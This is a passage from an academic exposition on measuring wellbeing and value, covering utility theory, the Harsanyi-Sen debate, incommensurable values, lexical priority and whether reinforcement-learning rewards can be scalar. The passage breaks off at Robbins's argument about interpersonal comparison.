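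Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. If the steps between answers on a wellbeing scale can be spaced in any way, about 60% of the results can change sign. They also ran experiments on how people use these scales, and found that most people's steps are equal or nearly so. If they allow only the unevenness they consider plausible given this finding, the figure falls to about 25%. Very precise estimates and those from natural experiments are less likely to change sign.

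The 60% figure is lower than Bond and Lang's "almost every" because Bond and Lang also worry that people who choose the same answer may feel quite differently. Liu and Netzer (2023) proposed using response times to address this. People answer faster when their happiness is well inside a category than when it is close to the border, so response times indicate how happiness varies among people who gave the same answer. This is useful, but anyone who converted seconds into amounts of happiness would again be relying on a correlated magnitude, as Russell described. Kaiser and Lepinteur think the worry is minor, since they got almost the same results when they let people answer on a continuous scale.

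Their experiments are the best evidence so far that the steps are roughly equal. The experiments can show that people treat the steps as equal, but von Kries would have asked what makes those people right. If many people's judgements about the sizes of differences turned out to be consistent with one another, one could reasonably answer that nothing more is needed.

Even mildly uneven spacing matters for some purposes. Kaiser and Lepinteur found it fairly secure that unemployment goes with lower satisfaction and higher income with greater satisfaction, but the ratio between the two effects varies substantially across the spacings they consider plausible. A government that relies on these surveys can be fairly confident that losing a job makes people less satisfied, but not about how much extra income would make up for it.

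## Numbers from comparisons and gambles

Economists in the early twentieth century stopped looking for a unit of feeling because they found they could explain prices without one. According to Moscati (2011), the earlier utility theorists Jevons, Menger and Walras still thought that measuring something means finding its ratio to a unit. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto gave this up. He held that people's choices reveal only the order of their preferences from worse to better, a position called ordinalism.

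Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, put Pareto's proof into words. If we know how much utility a person gets from every basket of goods, we can work out which of any two baskets they will choose. But we can't work out the amounts from the choices, because the squares of those amounts would lead to the same choices. We could number five baskets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and the person's purchases would fit all three series equally well.

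Hicks and Allen then rebuilt the theory of prices without amounts of utility. They asked how many eggs would exactly make up for losing a slice of bread, rather than how much satisfaction a person gets from one more slice. The answer depends only on which baskets of goods the person finds equally good. Edgeworth had defended measurable utility as necessary for theories of public finance. Hicks replied that economists could keep those theories as special cases that depend on an added ethical postulate. But anyone who wants to know how much better one thing is than another would still need numbers for that postulate, and purchases do not supply them.

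### Ranked differences

Pareto had also discussed whether people can rank the moves from one basket to another. Moscati traces cardinal utility, which has an interval scale, to this discussion in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*. In 1934 the Polish economist Oskar Lange pointed out that such a ranking would greatly narrow the choice of numbers for the baskets. Suppose we number three baskets 1, 2 and 3. The two steps between them are equal, but if we square the numbers to get 1, 4 and 9, the second step is larger. A person who can say whether the steps are equal can therefore rule out one of the two series.

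This method uses judgements about pairs of differences, such as whether having $10 instead of nothing is a greater improvement than having $110 instead of $100. Franz Alt showed in 1936 how to derive numbers from such judgements. In a common modern version, the judgements have to meet five conditions.

- The person can compare any two differences, and the comparisons are transitive.
- If A exceeds B by more than C exceeds D, then going from A down to B is a greater loss than going from C down to D.
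- Differences add up: if the step from C to B is at least as great as the step from F to E, and the step from B to A is at least as great as the step from E to D, then the whole way from C to A is at least as great as the whole way from F to D.
- There are enough outcomes to mark off any smaller difference inside a larger one.
- No difference is infinitely greater than another, so enough equal steps will cover any distance.

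If the judgements meet these conditions, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that a larger judged difference always corresponds to a larger numerical difference. The numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation. We can find them by looking for the outcome that the person places halfway between two others, then for the quarter points, and so on.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If there are only three outcomes and the second step is larger than the first, we can number them either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 10. Basu (1982), in *Determinateness of the Utility Function*, shows that Lange's conclusion held in the 1930s because economists tacitly assumed an unrestricted range of options. In modern choice theory, it holds if utility is continuous and the options form an unbroken range, but not in general.

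Von Kries asked what, other than stipulation, could make two steps in feeling equal. The third condition partly answers him, because a person's judgements can fail it. But even judgements that meet it leave some of the measurement to convention. Suppose someone judges that four outcomes are equally spaced. We can number them 0, 1, 2 and 3 and treat the judgements as being about differences, or number them 1, 2, 4 and 8 and treat them as being about ratios, and both readings fit everything the person has said. The theorem makes the numbers unique only once we have decided to represent the judgements by subtraction.

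Most economists objected more simply that these judgements come from introspection and not from choice. Psychologists were more tolerant. *Beyond choice* quotes Luce and Suppes, who wrote in 1965 that the idea of a numerical strength of preference was "much too appealing to be abruptly dropped". Baccelli and Mongin (2016) credit the philosopher Patrick Suppes with a position between the two camps, on which utilities represent differences in preference but are still empirically connected to choices. For example, a hotel might offer a guest either a better room or a better dinner, and her choice would show which improvement is greater for her. This works only if the value of the better dinner does not depend on which room she has.

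### Trade-offs between two attributes

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey turned such trade-offs into a general method, additive conjoint measurement. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* also credits the economist Gérard Debreu, who introduced it in 1960. The method answers Norman Campbell's demand for physical addition by building a scale for things that nobody can lay end to end or weigh together. *Fundamental Measurement* quotes Luce and Tukey as explaining that they replace combinations of one kind of quantity with pairs formed from two kinds.

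Suppose Maria is looking for a flat and cares about its size and the walk to work. We use the difference between a 20-minute walk and a 30-minute walk as a unit of measurement.

1. We ask how large a flat 30 minutes away would have to be to be as good as one of 40 square metres 20 minutes away. She says 50.
2. We ask the same about a flat of 50 square metres 20 minutes away. She says 64.
3. We ask again about 64 square metres, and she says 84.

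Each increase in size exactly makes up for the same ten minutes, so the steps from 40 to 50, from 50 to 64 and from 64 to 84 are equal in value. We can therefore number the four sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3. Maria only has to say which flats are equally good, and Hicks and Allen allowed that information. She doesn't have to say how pleased she would be or compare two differences directly.

The data are a ranking of all combinations of the two attributes. The ranking has to be complete and transitive, and it must always be possible to make up for a change in one attribute by changing the other. No difference may be infinitely great compared with another. Two further conditions matter most. Independence requires that if Maria prefers the larger of two flats when both are 20 minutes away, she also prefers it when both are 30 minutes away. Double cancellation requires her trade-offs to be consistent with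 one another. Suppose she says that 40 square metres at 30 minutes is as good as 50 at 37 minutes. She has already said that 50 at 20 minutes is as good as 64 at 30. Double cancellation then requires 40 at 20 minutes to be as good as 64 at 37, because the extra size and the extra walking each come to two steps, but she may disagree when we ask her.

If all the conditions hold, we can assign numbers to sizes and to distances so that the better flat always has the larger sum. We can add a different constant to each set of numbers, but if we multiply one set by a positive number, we must multiply the other by the same number. Otherwise a step in size would no longer balance the same step in distance. Both scales are therefore interval scales with a common unit. When each attribute has only a few levels, the ranking may also allow other changes to the numbers.

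The sum is again partly a convention. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) gives the momentum of moving bodies as an example of a conjoint structure. Physicists calculate momentum by multiplying mass by velocity, but adding the logarithms of mass and velocity puts the bodies in the same order.

Independence is a strong condition for moral and personal values. Dancy's example of the funny remark fails it, because a funnier remark may be better at a party but worse at a funeral. Values closer to Maria's also fail it. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, considers scoring whole lives by adding up values for health, pollution, house size, education and food, and finds it implausible that these factors are separable. A large garden, for instance, is worth more to someone healthy enough to use it.

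### A 0.7 chance of recovery

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived numbers from preferences between gambles in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Suppose a patient faces three possible outcomes. In A she recovers fully, in B she walks with a stick, and in C she stays in bed. She considers B exactly as good as an operation that has a 0.7 chance of A and otherwise leads to C. If we give A the number 1 and C the number 0, then B gets 0.7, because that is the expected value of the operation:

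0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Her preferences between gambles have to meet four conditions.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers a first gamble to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some chance of A with C otherwise is exactly as good as B.
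- Independence: if she prefers B to C, she also prefers a coin toss between B and any outcome D to a coin toss between C and D, and the same holds for other chances and for gambles in place of outcomes.

Philosophers dispute whether completeness and continuity hold for some moral goods. If all four conditions hold, the proof is short when there is a best outcome A and a worst outcome C. Continuity means that every other outcome is as good as some gamble between A and C, and we use the chance of A in that gamble as the outcome's number. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching gamble between A and C, and the patient will find the new gamble as good as the old one. The new gamble also has only A and C as final outcomes, and its total chance of A is the average of the original outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the gamble's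 expected utility. A larger chance of A is better, so she ranks all gambles by expected utility.

Suppose walking with a frame has the number 0.3, and a drug gives her an even chance of walking with a stick or with a frame. The drug is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so it is as good as a 50% chance of full recovery and a 50% chance of C. She should prefer an operation with a 60% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of C.

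These utilities are also unique only up to a positive affine transformation. If we multiply them by 10 and add 20, A becomes 30, B becomes 27 and C becomes 20. The difference between A and B goes from 0.3 to 3, and the difference between B and C from 0.7 to 7, so the ratio of the differences is still 3 to 7. But B is now 0.9 times A instead of 0.7 times. The patient's preferences therefore do not support the claim that B is 0.7 times as good as A, which depended on the numbers we first chose.

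Greaves explains that gambles yield a scale for much the same reason that trade-offs between attributes do. The outcome if a coin lands heads and the outcome if it lands tails can be treated as two attributes, like size and distance. Independence is more plausible here than for gardens and health, because only one of the two outcomes will happen, so neither can make the other better or worse.

### Caution about good itself

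Many economists have warned against concluding that the step from bed to a stick is more than twice as great an improvement for the patient as the step from a stick to full recovery. In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg argued that the new utilities came from different operations than the quantities earlier economists had in mind, and need not agree with them. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that their scale had normative significance, and that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing it with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations".

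The economist Amartya Sen made this objection to John Harsanyi, who had used these utilities to defend utilitarianism. Sen accepted that they matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no reason why claims about a person's welfare had to refer to them. John Weymark later formalised the criticism. Any increasing function of the patient's utilities, such as their squares, ranks the three outcomes the same way. Only the utilities themselves also give the patient's ranking of gambles when averaged, but Harsanyi had not shown that a measure of welfare must do that.

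The numbers derived from a person's choices between gambles could differ from how good the outcomes are for her. Suppose there are facts about how good each outcome is for a person, and that for both Vera and Clara, A is worth 100, B is worth 49 and C is worth 0. Vera is neutral about risks to her good, so she chooses the gamble with the highest expected good. Clara is cautious about such risks, and chooses the gamble with the highest expected square root of good. The square roots are 10, 7 and 0, so Clara is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. Vera would be indifferent if the chance of A were 0.49.

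| | A | B | C | From C up to B | From B up to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 49 | 0 | 49 | 51 |
| Vera's utility | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Clara's utility | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Clara and Vera both meet all four conditions, because each maximises the expectation of something. The conditions require Clara to be consistent about risk and allow her to be cautious about good. But her utilities put the larger improvement in the wrong place. They also match those of a third person who is neutral about risk and for whom B really is worth 70, so no choice between gambles over these outcomes could distinguish the two.

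Harsanyi replied that if we use a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities whenever we evaluate a policy, refusing to call them a measure of welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". That does not answer Sen, since the question is whether we should use them that way. The philosopher John Broome gives a better argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He defends what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis (after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli), which says that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives them at least as great an expectation of their good. Clara's preferences violate this if 100, 49 and 0 are the true amounts of her good. But Broome doubts that people have a clear idea of such amounts before they weigh risks. If the idea of "how much better" comes from weighing, then saying that B is worth 0.7 only summarizes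 how Clara weighs it, and there is no separate amount of 49 for her to be cautious about.

Greaves develops this into a defence of Harsanyi. She compares "wellbeing" to "big". Everyone can say which of two cube-shaped parcels is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. She thinks that "wellbeing", as utilitarians used it before the 1940s, was probably similarly indeterminate. On this view Harsanyi was free to make it precise using gambles, much as modern physicists decide whether the old word "mass" will mean mass at rest or mass that grows with speed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered a similar comparison with temperature, which people could once only rank and which acquired a more definite scale as thermometry developed.

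Greaves also asks where a rival scale such as 100, 49 and 0 could come from, and knows of only three suggestions that do not rely on gambles. One is to count the distinguishable states of happiness between two outcomes, which is close to Edgeworth's unit. Another is to use whatever quantity in the brain determines happiness, such as a rate of neural firing. The third is to find attributes of a life whose values can actually be added together. All three depend on facts that nobody has established, and the first two also require wellbeing to consist in happiness.

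This makes it hard to insist that utilities from gambles are the wrong numbers, but we still need a reason to prefer them to other scales. If several scales are equally good candidates, Sen is as free to make "wellbeing" precise in his way as Harsanyi is in his, and Clara's first improvement will be larger on one scale and her second larger on the other. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

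Sen also had a source for his welfare numbers in mind. In an imaginary dialogue that Greaves quotes, the speaker who represents him says that they reflect "my views of the welfare levels and gaps". Greaves objects that introspection alone can't guarantee that a word has a definite meaning. That is fair, but judgements about gaps are more constrained than Greaves suggests, because they can fail the conditions on ranked differences. If the gaps people report matched their utilities from gambles, the choice between Sen's scale and Harsanyi's would matter less in practice.

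### Francs, gambles and ranked differences

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, tested this on 47 economics students in France. In the gambling part, each student compared two prospects. One gave a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise paid 2,000. The other gave the same chance of a larger prize but otherwise paid only 1,000. The researchers raised the larger prize until the student found the two equally good, which happened at 8,048 francs on average. They then replaced the 5,000 with the student's answer and repeated the procedure until they had six steps. Like Maria's steps in floor area, these are equal because each makes up for the same loss, here 1,000 francs when the student doesn't win the larger prize.

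The other part had no gambles. The students named an amount that would improve on their first answer as much as that answer improved on 5,000 francs, and went on in the same way. The table gives the average amounts in francs.

| Equal steps above 5,000 francs | From gambles | From ranked differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the gambles) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
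| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the columns is statistically significant (p-values from 0.118 to 0.211). This doesn't show that the columns are the same, since all five differences go in one direction and the last is about 12%. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the students gave too much weight to the first step because they kept referring back to it. When the researchers fitted a curve to each student's answers, the curves from the two methods did not differ reliably either.

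The amounts in the gambling column grew slightly more slowly than those in the other column. If the students had been cautious about good itself, as Clara is, they would have needed ever larger prizes to accept the gambles, and the amounts in the gambling column would have grown faster.

But the students were clearly more cautious about one gamble than expected utility theory predicts. The researchers asked 34 of them what guaranteed amount was as good as a two-thirds chance of the top prize and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. If they maximised expected utility, the answer should have been four steps out of six, or about 18,000 francs. On average they said 13,329. The corresponding questions with a one-third chance gave no such discrepancy. Abdellaoui and colleagues explain both results by prospect theory, in which people adjust each probability before multiplying it by the value of the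 outcome. Earlier experiments had found that people typically treat a one-third chance as about one third but a two-thirds chance as about 51%. With those weights, the remaining differences between the measurements were small enough to be due to chance.

This is some evidence for Harsanyi's side, since the gambles, once corrected, gave nearly the same scale as the judgements Sen appeals to. The evidence is limited to averages, because individual students' results were too noisy to test. The students were also not playing for real money. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that their gambling questions may lead people to compare improvements anyway, which would make the agreement less surprising. But they cite a similar result by Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999), who asked about time spent with migraine.

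The correction creates a problem for Harsanyi, because people who weight probabilities in this way violate the independence condition, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not apply to them. Broome can reply that his hypothesis concerns what is good for people, not how they choose. A doctor who infers a patient's values from her choices cannot give this reply. If the patient weights probabilities as the students did, she treats a 0.7 chance of recovery as only a little better than an even one. She therefore values walking with a stick roughly halfway between staying in bed and recovering fully, and a doctor who records its value as 0.7 has overestimated it.

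## Values that resist a single scale

A patient who judges a 0.7 chance of full recovery exactly as good as being sure of walking with a stick has made a precise comparison. Some choices don't allow such comparisons. People may be unable to rank very different lives, even as equals, which seems to violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition. Values that always come first violate their continuity condition, because no gamble that puts such a value at risk is exactly as good as a safe option.

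### A lawyer and a clarinettist

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose Nadia has this choice, knows a great deal about both careers, and still thinks that neither is better. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out, to show that the two careers are not equally good either.

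1. Neither career is better than the other as a career for Nadia.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the legal career without it.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The better-paid legal career would then be better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3.
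5. So neither original career is better, and they are not equally good.

No single set of numbers fits these judgements. If law gets 50, music must also get 50, because neither is better. Any raise that improves law then puts it above 50 and therefore above music. Duncan Luce, one of the inventors of conjoint measurement, published a version of this argument for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

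Raz accepted the conclusion and called such options incomparable. On his view, Nadia has good reasons for each career and may choose either. He also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that people who see a spouse's companionship as having a price are not capable of that kind of companionship. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, since anyone who chose the money would then be acting against reason.

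In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that options like Nadia's can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". Her main example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small difference in creativity cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

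Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking enough grains leaves no heap. If "comparable with" is vague in the same way, a long series of harmless-looking steps proves nothing. The objection is serious because Chang's argument needs every step to work.

John Broome thinks vagueness explains Nadia's case too. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares "better" with "redder". Pure red is redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple is less red than that orange, but some colours between the red and the purple are neither definitely redder nor definitely less red than the orange. We could make "redder" exact in many ways, and these would rank such colours differently. If "better" is like this,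 each exact version ranks one of law and music above the other or ranks them equally, but the versions give different results. Step 1 of the argument is then not true, because it is indefinite whether law is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, likewise objects that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

Or perhaps one career is better and Nadia can't tell which. If law is worth 50 and music 57, a small raise would not put law ahead, and she might sincerely make all the judgements in the argument. This is hard to refute, because her failure to tell which career is better does not prove that neither is. But if Nadia knows what both lives would be like, it is hard to say what fact she is missing.

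### The student who changed his mind

During the Second World War, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving France to fight the Germans. Broome extends the story over two days. On the first day, the student could travel to Britain fairly safely, but he decides to stay. On the second day, only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. He never rejects an option that is definitely better than the one he chooses, yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one.

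Broome thinks that if staying and leaving are incomparable, we may have to say that the student did nothing wrong. If "better" is vague instead, he did do something wrong, because every exact version of "better" makes one of his two choices wrong. If a version puts the safe route above staying, he was wrong to stay when he could have taken the safe route. If it doesn't, it must put staying above the dangerous route, since the safe route is better than the dangerous one, and he was wrong to leave by the dangerous route.

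Chang, in her chapter of the collection, denies that someone in this position must have made a mistake. People sometimes lose something by changing direction, and she thinks hard choices give them the freedom to do so. She also points out that we can settle a vague case by deciding how to use the word. If it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and nothing is left to find out. But if Nadia decides to call law "better", she still has to work out how the two careers compare, which is a good reason to doubt that her difficulty is only about a word. The disagreement over the student is narrower, since Broome also allows him to change his mind on the second day, though the student may have made a mistake by staying on the first.

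These explanations have different consequences for putting numbers on careers. If Nadia is merely ignorant, there is a correct set of numbers, but we may fail to find it. If "better" is vague, many sets are equally correct. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, no single set is correct.

### Utility functions that must agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that people may be unable to rank every pair of options. They thought a theory without completeness was possible and would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they found it less satisfactory and did not work it out. Aumann developed such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He looked for a single function that gives a higher expected value to whichever of two gambles a person prefers, and equal values if the person is indifferent. The function also gives different numbers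 to options that the person has not ranked, so a higher number does not always mean that the person prefers that option. One of Aumann's theorems was false as stated, and he published a correction in 1964.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utility functions, U, instead. A gamble p is at least as good as a gamble q exactly when every function in the set agrees:

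E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. In the working version of the paper, Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists if the preferences meet the independence condition and a slightly stronger form of continuity, given a technical condition on the range of outcomes. Suppose that two functions are enough for Nadia, one that favours security and one that favours artistic work.

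| Career | Security function | Artistic function | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Law with a raise | 6.1 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Music | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Music with a raise | 4.1 | 7.1 | 11.2 |

Both functions rank law with a raise above law. They rank law and music differently, with or without the raise, so together they reproduce all of Nadia's judgements. The last column is a function of Aumann's kind. It is consistent with her preferences, but it also ranks music above law. Someone who saw only that column could not tell that she has no such preference.

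The set of functions can also rank gambles whose outcomes it leaves unranked. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a case of this form in 2010. Suppose a coin toss will decide Nadia's career, and she can choose between two plans. Under the first plan, heads gives her law with a raise and tails gives her music with a raise. Under the second, heads gives her music and tails gives her law, both without a raise. The first plan has expected values of 5.1 and 5.6 on the two functions, and the second has 5 and 5.5, so both functions favour the first. But if the coin lands heads, the first plan gives her law with a raise instead of music, which she does not think is better. If it lands tails, the first plan gives her music with a raise instead of law, which she does not think is better either. Hare argues that she should still choose the first plan. This seems right, because both plans give her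 the same chance of each career and only the first adds money.

The main drawback of this approach is that it leaves some choices open. Somebody also has to decide which functions belong in the set, and adding a function can remove rankings but never create one. The mathematics is also compatible with more than one explanation of why Nadia's careers are unranked. Broome could treat each function as one exact version of "better", while Raz could say that the careers are incomparable because the functions disagree.

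If each career is given a range of numbers, overlap between the ranges can't explain why a small raise improves law when neither law nor music is better than the other. Suppose law is given 40 to 60 and music 45 to 58. A small raise would move law only to 41 to 61, which overlaps with its old range just as law overlaps with music. Chang argues more generally in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that such ranges are incompatible with parity.

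### When one value always comes first

A value has lexical priority over another if we rank options by the first value and use the other only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the next. James Griffin calls this "trumping", meaning that any amount of the higher value, however small, outranks any amount of the lower. Someone who ranks options this way can satisfy completeness, but not continuity.

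Suppose a bus company gives passengers' lives lexical priority over their time. The usual road is perfectly safe and gets everyone there on time. A faster road gets everyone there ten minutes early with probability p, but otherwise a passenger dies. The company must reject the faster road for every p below 1, even 0.999999, where the risk of a death is one in a million. If p is exactly 1, the faster road is better. So no value of p makes the two roads equally good, although continuity requires one.

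The same problem appears if we try to assign utilities. Let arriving early have utility 1 and a death utility 0. The faster road, which has probability p of an early arrival and otherwise leads to a death, then has expected utility p. Arriving on time must be worth more than every p below 1, so its utility must be at least 1. But it must also be worth less than arriving early, so its utility must be below 1, and no number meets both conditions.

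Real roads are never perfectly safe, so the company would have to choose the safest road even if it took hours longer. Time would matter only when two roads were exactly equally dangerous. Few people who say that lives come first want this. The company could ignore any risk below, say, two in a million, but a million trips that each carry a one-in-a-million risk have about a 63% chance of causing at least one death. The company would then allow each trip on its own but forbid the year's timetable as a whole.

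A large finite weight avoids these problems by giving up strict priority. Suppose a death costs 1,000,000 points and each minute saved for a passenger earns 1. As long as less than a million minutes are at stake, the company will never accept a certain death to save time. But a one-in-ten-million risk of death has an expected cost of only 0.1, so saving one passenger a single minute is enough to justify it. Raising the weight to a billion only moves the problem to smaller risks. In general, a weight W imitates lexical priority only if

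W × (smallest difference in risk) > (largest number of minutes at stake).

If the risks of two roads are either equal or differ by at least one in a thousand, and no choice saves more than 500 minutes, any weight on risk above 500,000 will always favor the safer road. With smaller differences in risk or larger savings of time, the company is trading lives for time, as it must to run buses at all.

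Someone can believe that no amount of saved time would make up for a death and still reject lexical priority. Let a death count as a loss of 1, and let n saved minutes be worth n/(n + 1,000,000). A million minutes are worth 0.5, and no number of minutes is worth 1. But one minute is worth about a millionth, so saving it can justify a risk of death below about one in a million. Griffin's "discontinuity", on which enough of one value outranks any amount of another, is weaker than lexical priority and allows a scale like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such superiority is compatible with cardinal measurement. The drawback is that a minute counts for less when other passengers have already saved many, although it is worth just as much to the person who gains it.

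Lexical priority can be impossible to express in numbers even when outcomes are certain. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical function can represent a lexical order on two values that both vary continuously. For example, if safety and speed can each take any value from 0 to 1 and safety has priority, no function can always give the better of two options the higher number.

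- At each level of safety, the fastest option is better than the slowest, so there is a gap between their two numbers.
- Every option at a higher level of safety gets a higher number than every option at a lower level, so the gaps for different levels do not overlap.
- Each gap contains at least one fraction, such as 3/7, so each level of safety has a fraction of its own.
- But there are more levels of safety between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, as Georg Cantor had proved. So there is no such function.

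If safety and speed each come in ten grades from 0 to 9, we can write the two grades as one number, with safety as the tens digit and speed as the units digit, so that 50 beats 49. These numbers rank guaranteed outcomes correctly, but they fail for gambles. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed 50 and a gamble with a 99% chance of 59 and a 1% chance of 49. The gamble averages 58.9, so choosing the higher average means taking the gamble, although it puts safety at risk for the sake of speed.

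Sets of utility functions do not help here, because Dubra and colleagues give up completeness but keep continuity.

### Rewards with several components

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward could account for every ability of intelligence. They argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that a machine should receive a vector, a list with one number for each objective.

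One argument against a single scale is that weighted sums miss some sensible compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. If the first objective has weight w and the second 1 − w, the policies get 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). The balanced policy wins only if w is both below 0.4 and above 0.6, which is impossible. Yet someone might reasonably prefer it. This counts against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general, since scoring each policy by its lower value gives 0, 4 and 0. Lexical priority is a stronger example, because Debreu showed that no real-valued function of the two values can represent it.

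Vectors also have practical advantages. A machine that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people change the trade-off they want. Vamplew and colleagues add that the machine could refer unfamiliar trade-offs to a human and explain afterwards what it gave up. But it still needs a rule for choosing between vectors, which they leave to a utility function or an overseer. A utility function brings back the single scale at the last step, and an overseer may be no better able than Nadia to rank the options.

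In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that a single reward presupposes completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. A designer who writes down a reward function therefore cannot express the view that happiness and justice are incomparable. They recommend being open to other ways of describing goals but do not reject rewards altogether.

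### Having to choose

People can choose between options without ranking them. A defender of single rewards can point out that a machine has to do something, as Nadia does, but if she takes up the clarinet, that doesn't show she has compared the careers. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two equally good piles of hay. Broome blames this on the ass's irrationality, since a rational agent can take one option without thinking it better. Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, or choosing something at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, or choosing something that is not worse than any alternative. If Nadia's careers are unranked, she can maximise by choosing either, though she cannot optimise.

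Chang thinks that a choice can be justified only if some positive relation, such as parity, holds between the options, and that a choice between incomparable options can't be justified. If she is right, we have a reason to hope that Nadia's careers are on a par, but the fact that Nadia has to choose between them is not evidence that they are.

Maximising can leave Nadia worse off through a series of choices that each seem permissible. Having chosen music over law, she might swap her musical career for a slightly worse legal career, then swap that for a slightly worse musical career, and finally pay to get her original musical career back. She would have lost money and gained nothing. She can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the first swap, because she has already turned down a better legal career. This rule requires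 her to remember her past choices, but not to rank law against music.

A reward function that gives law 10 and music 11 settles Nadia's choice, as a coin toss would, but unlike the toss it also implies how large a raise would make law better. A raise worth 0.9 leaves music ahead, and a raise worth 1.1 puts law ahead. The designer has therefore set an exact difference in value between the two careers, which Nadia's own judgements do not support.

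## Why adding up different people's good needs a common scale

Choosing for two people raises a problem even if each of them has a good scale of their own. Suppose a council can turn a plot of land into a tennis court or allotments. Ann wants the court, so her utilities are 1 for the court and 0 for the allotments. Ben wants the allotments, so his utilities are 0 for the court and 1 for the allotments. Each plan has a total utility of 1, so the plans tie.

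But numbers derived from a person's preferences between gambles are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can multiply Ann's by 3 and still represent her preferences correctly. The court then scores 3 and the allotments 1. If we triple Ben's numbers instead, the allotments win. Adding up their numbers therefore requires a common unit. It doesn't require a common zero, because adding 100 to all of Ann's numbers would raise both totals equally.

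### Jevons and Robbins

In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every feeling. A person who felt everything a thousand times as strongly would make the same choices, because all the feelings she weighed against each other would be enlarged equally. Jevons concluded that "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible". His theory of prices did not need one, because buyers and sellers weigh motives only within their own minds. Yet a few pages later he accepted the utilitarian theory of morals, without explaining how anyone could add up the happiness of minds that are inscrutable to each other.

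Lionel Robbins (1932) used the objection against an argument that most English economists of his day accepted:

1. The more income a person has, the less they value a little more.
2. So a rich person values an extra pound less than a poor person does.
3. So moving a pound from the rich to the poor raises total satisfaction, provided that production does not suffer.

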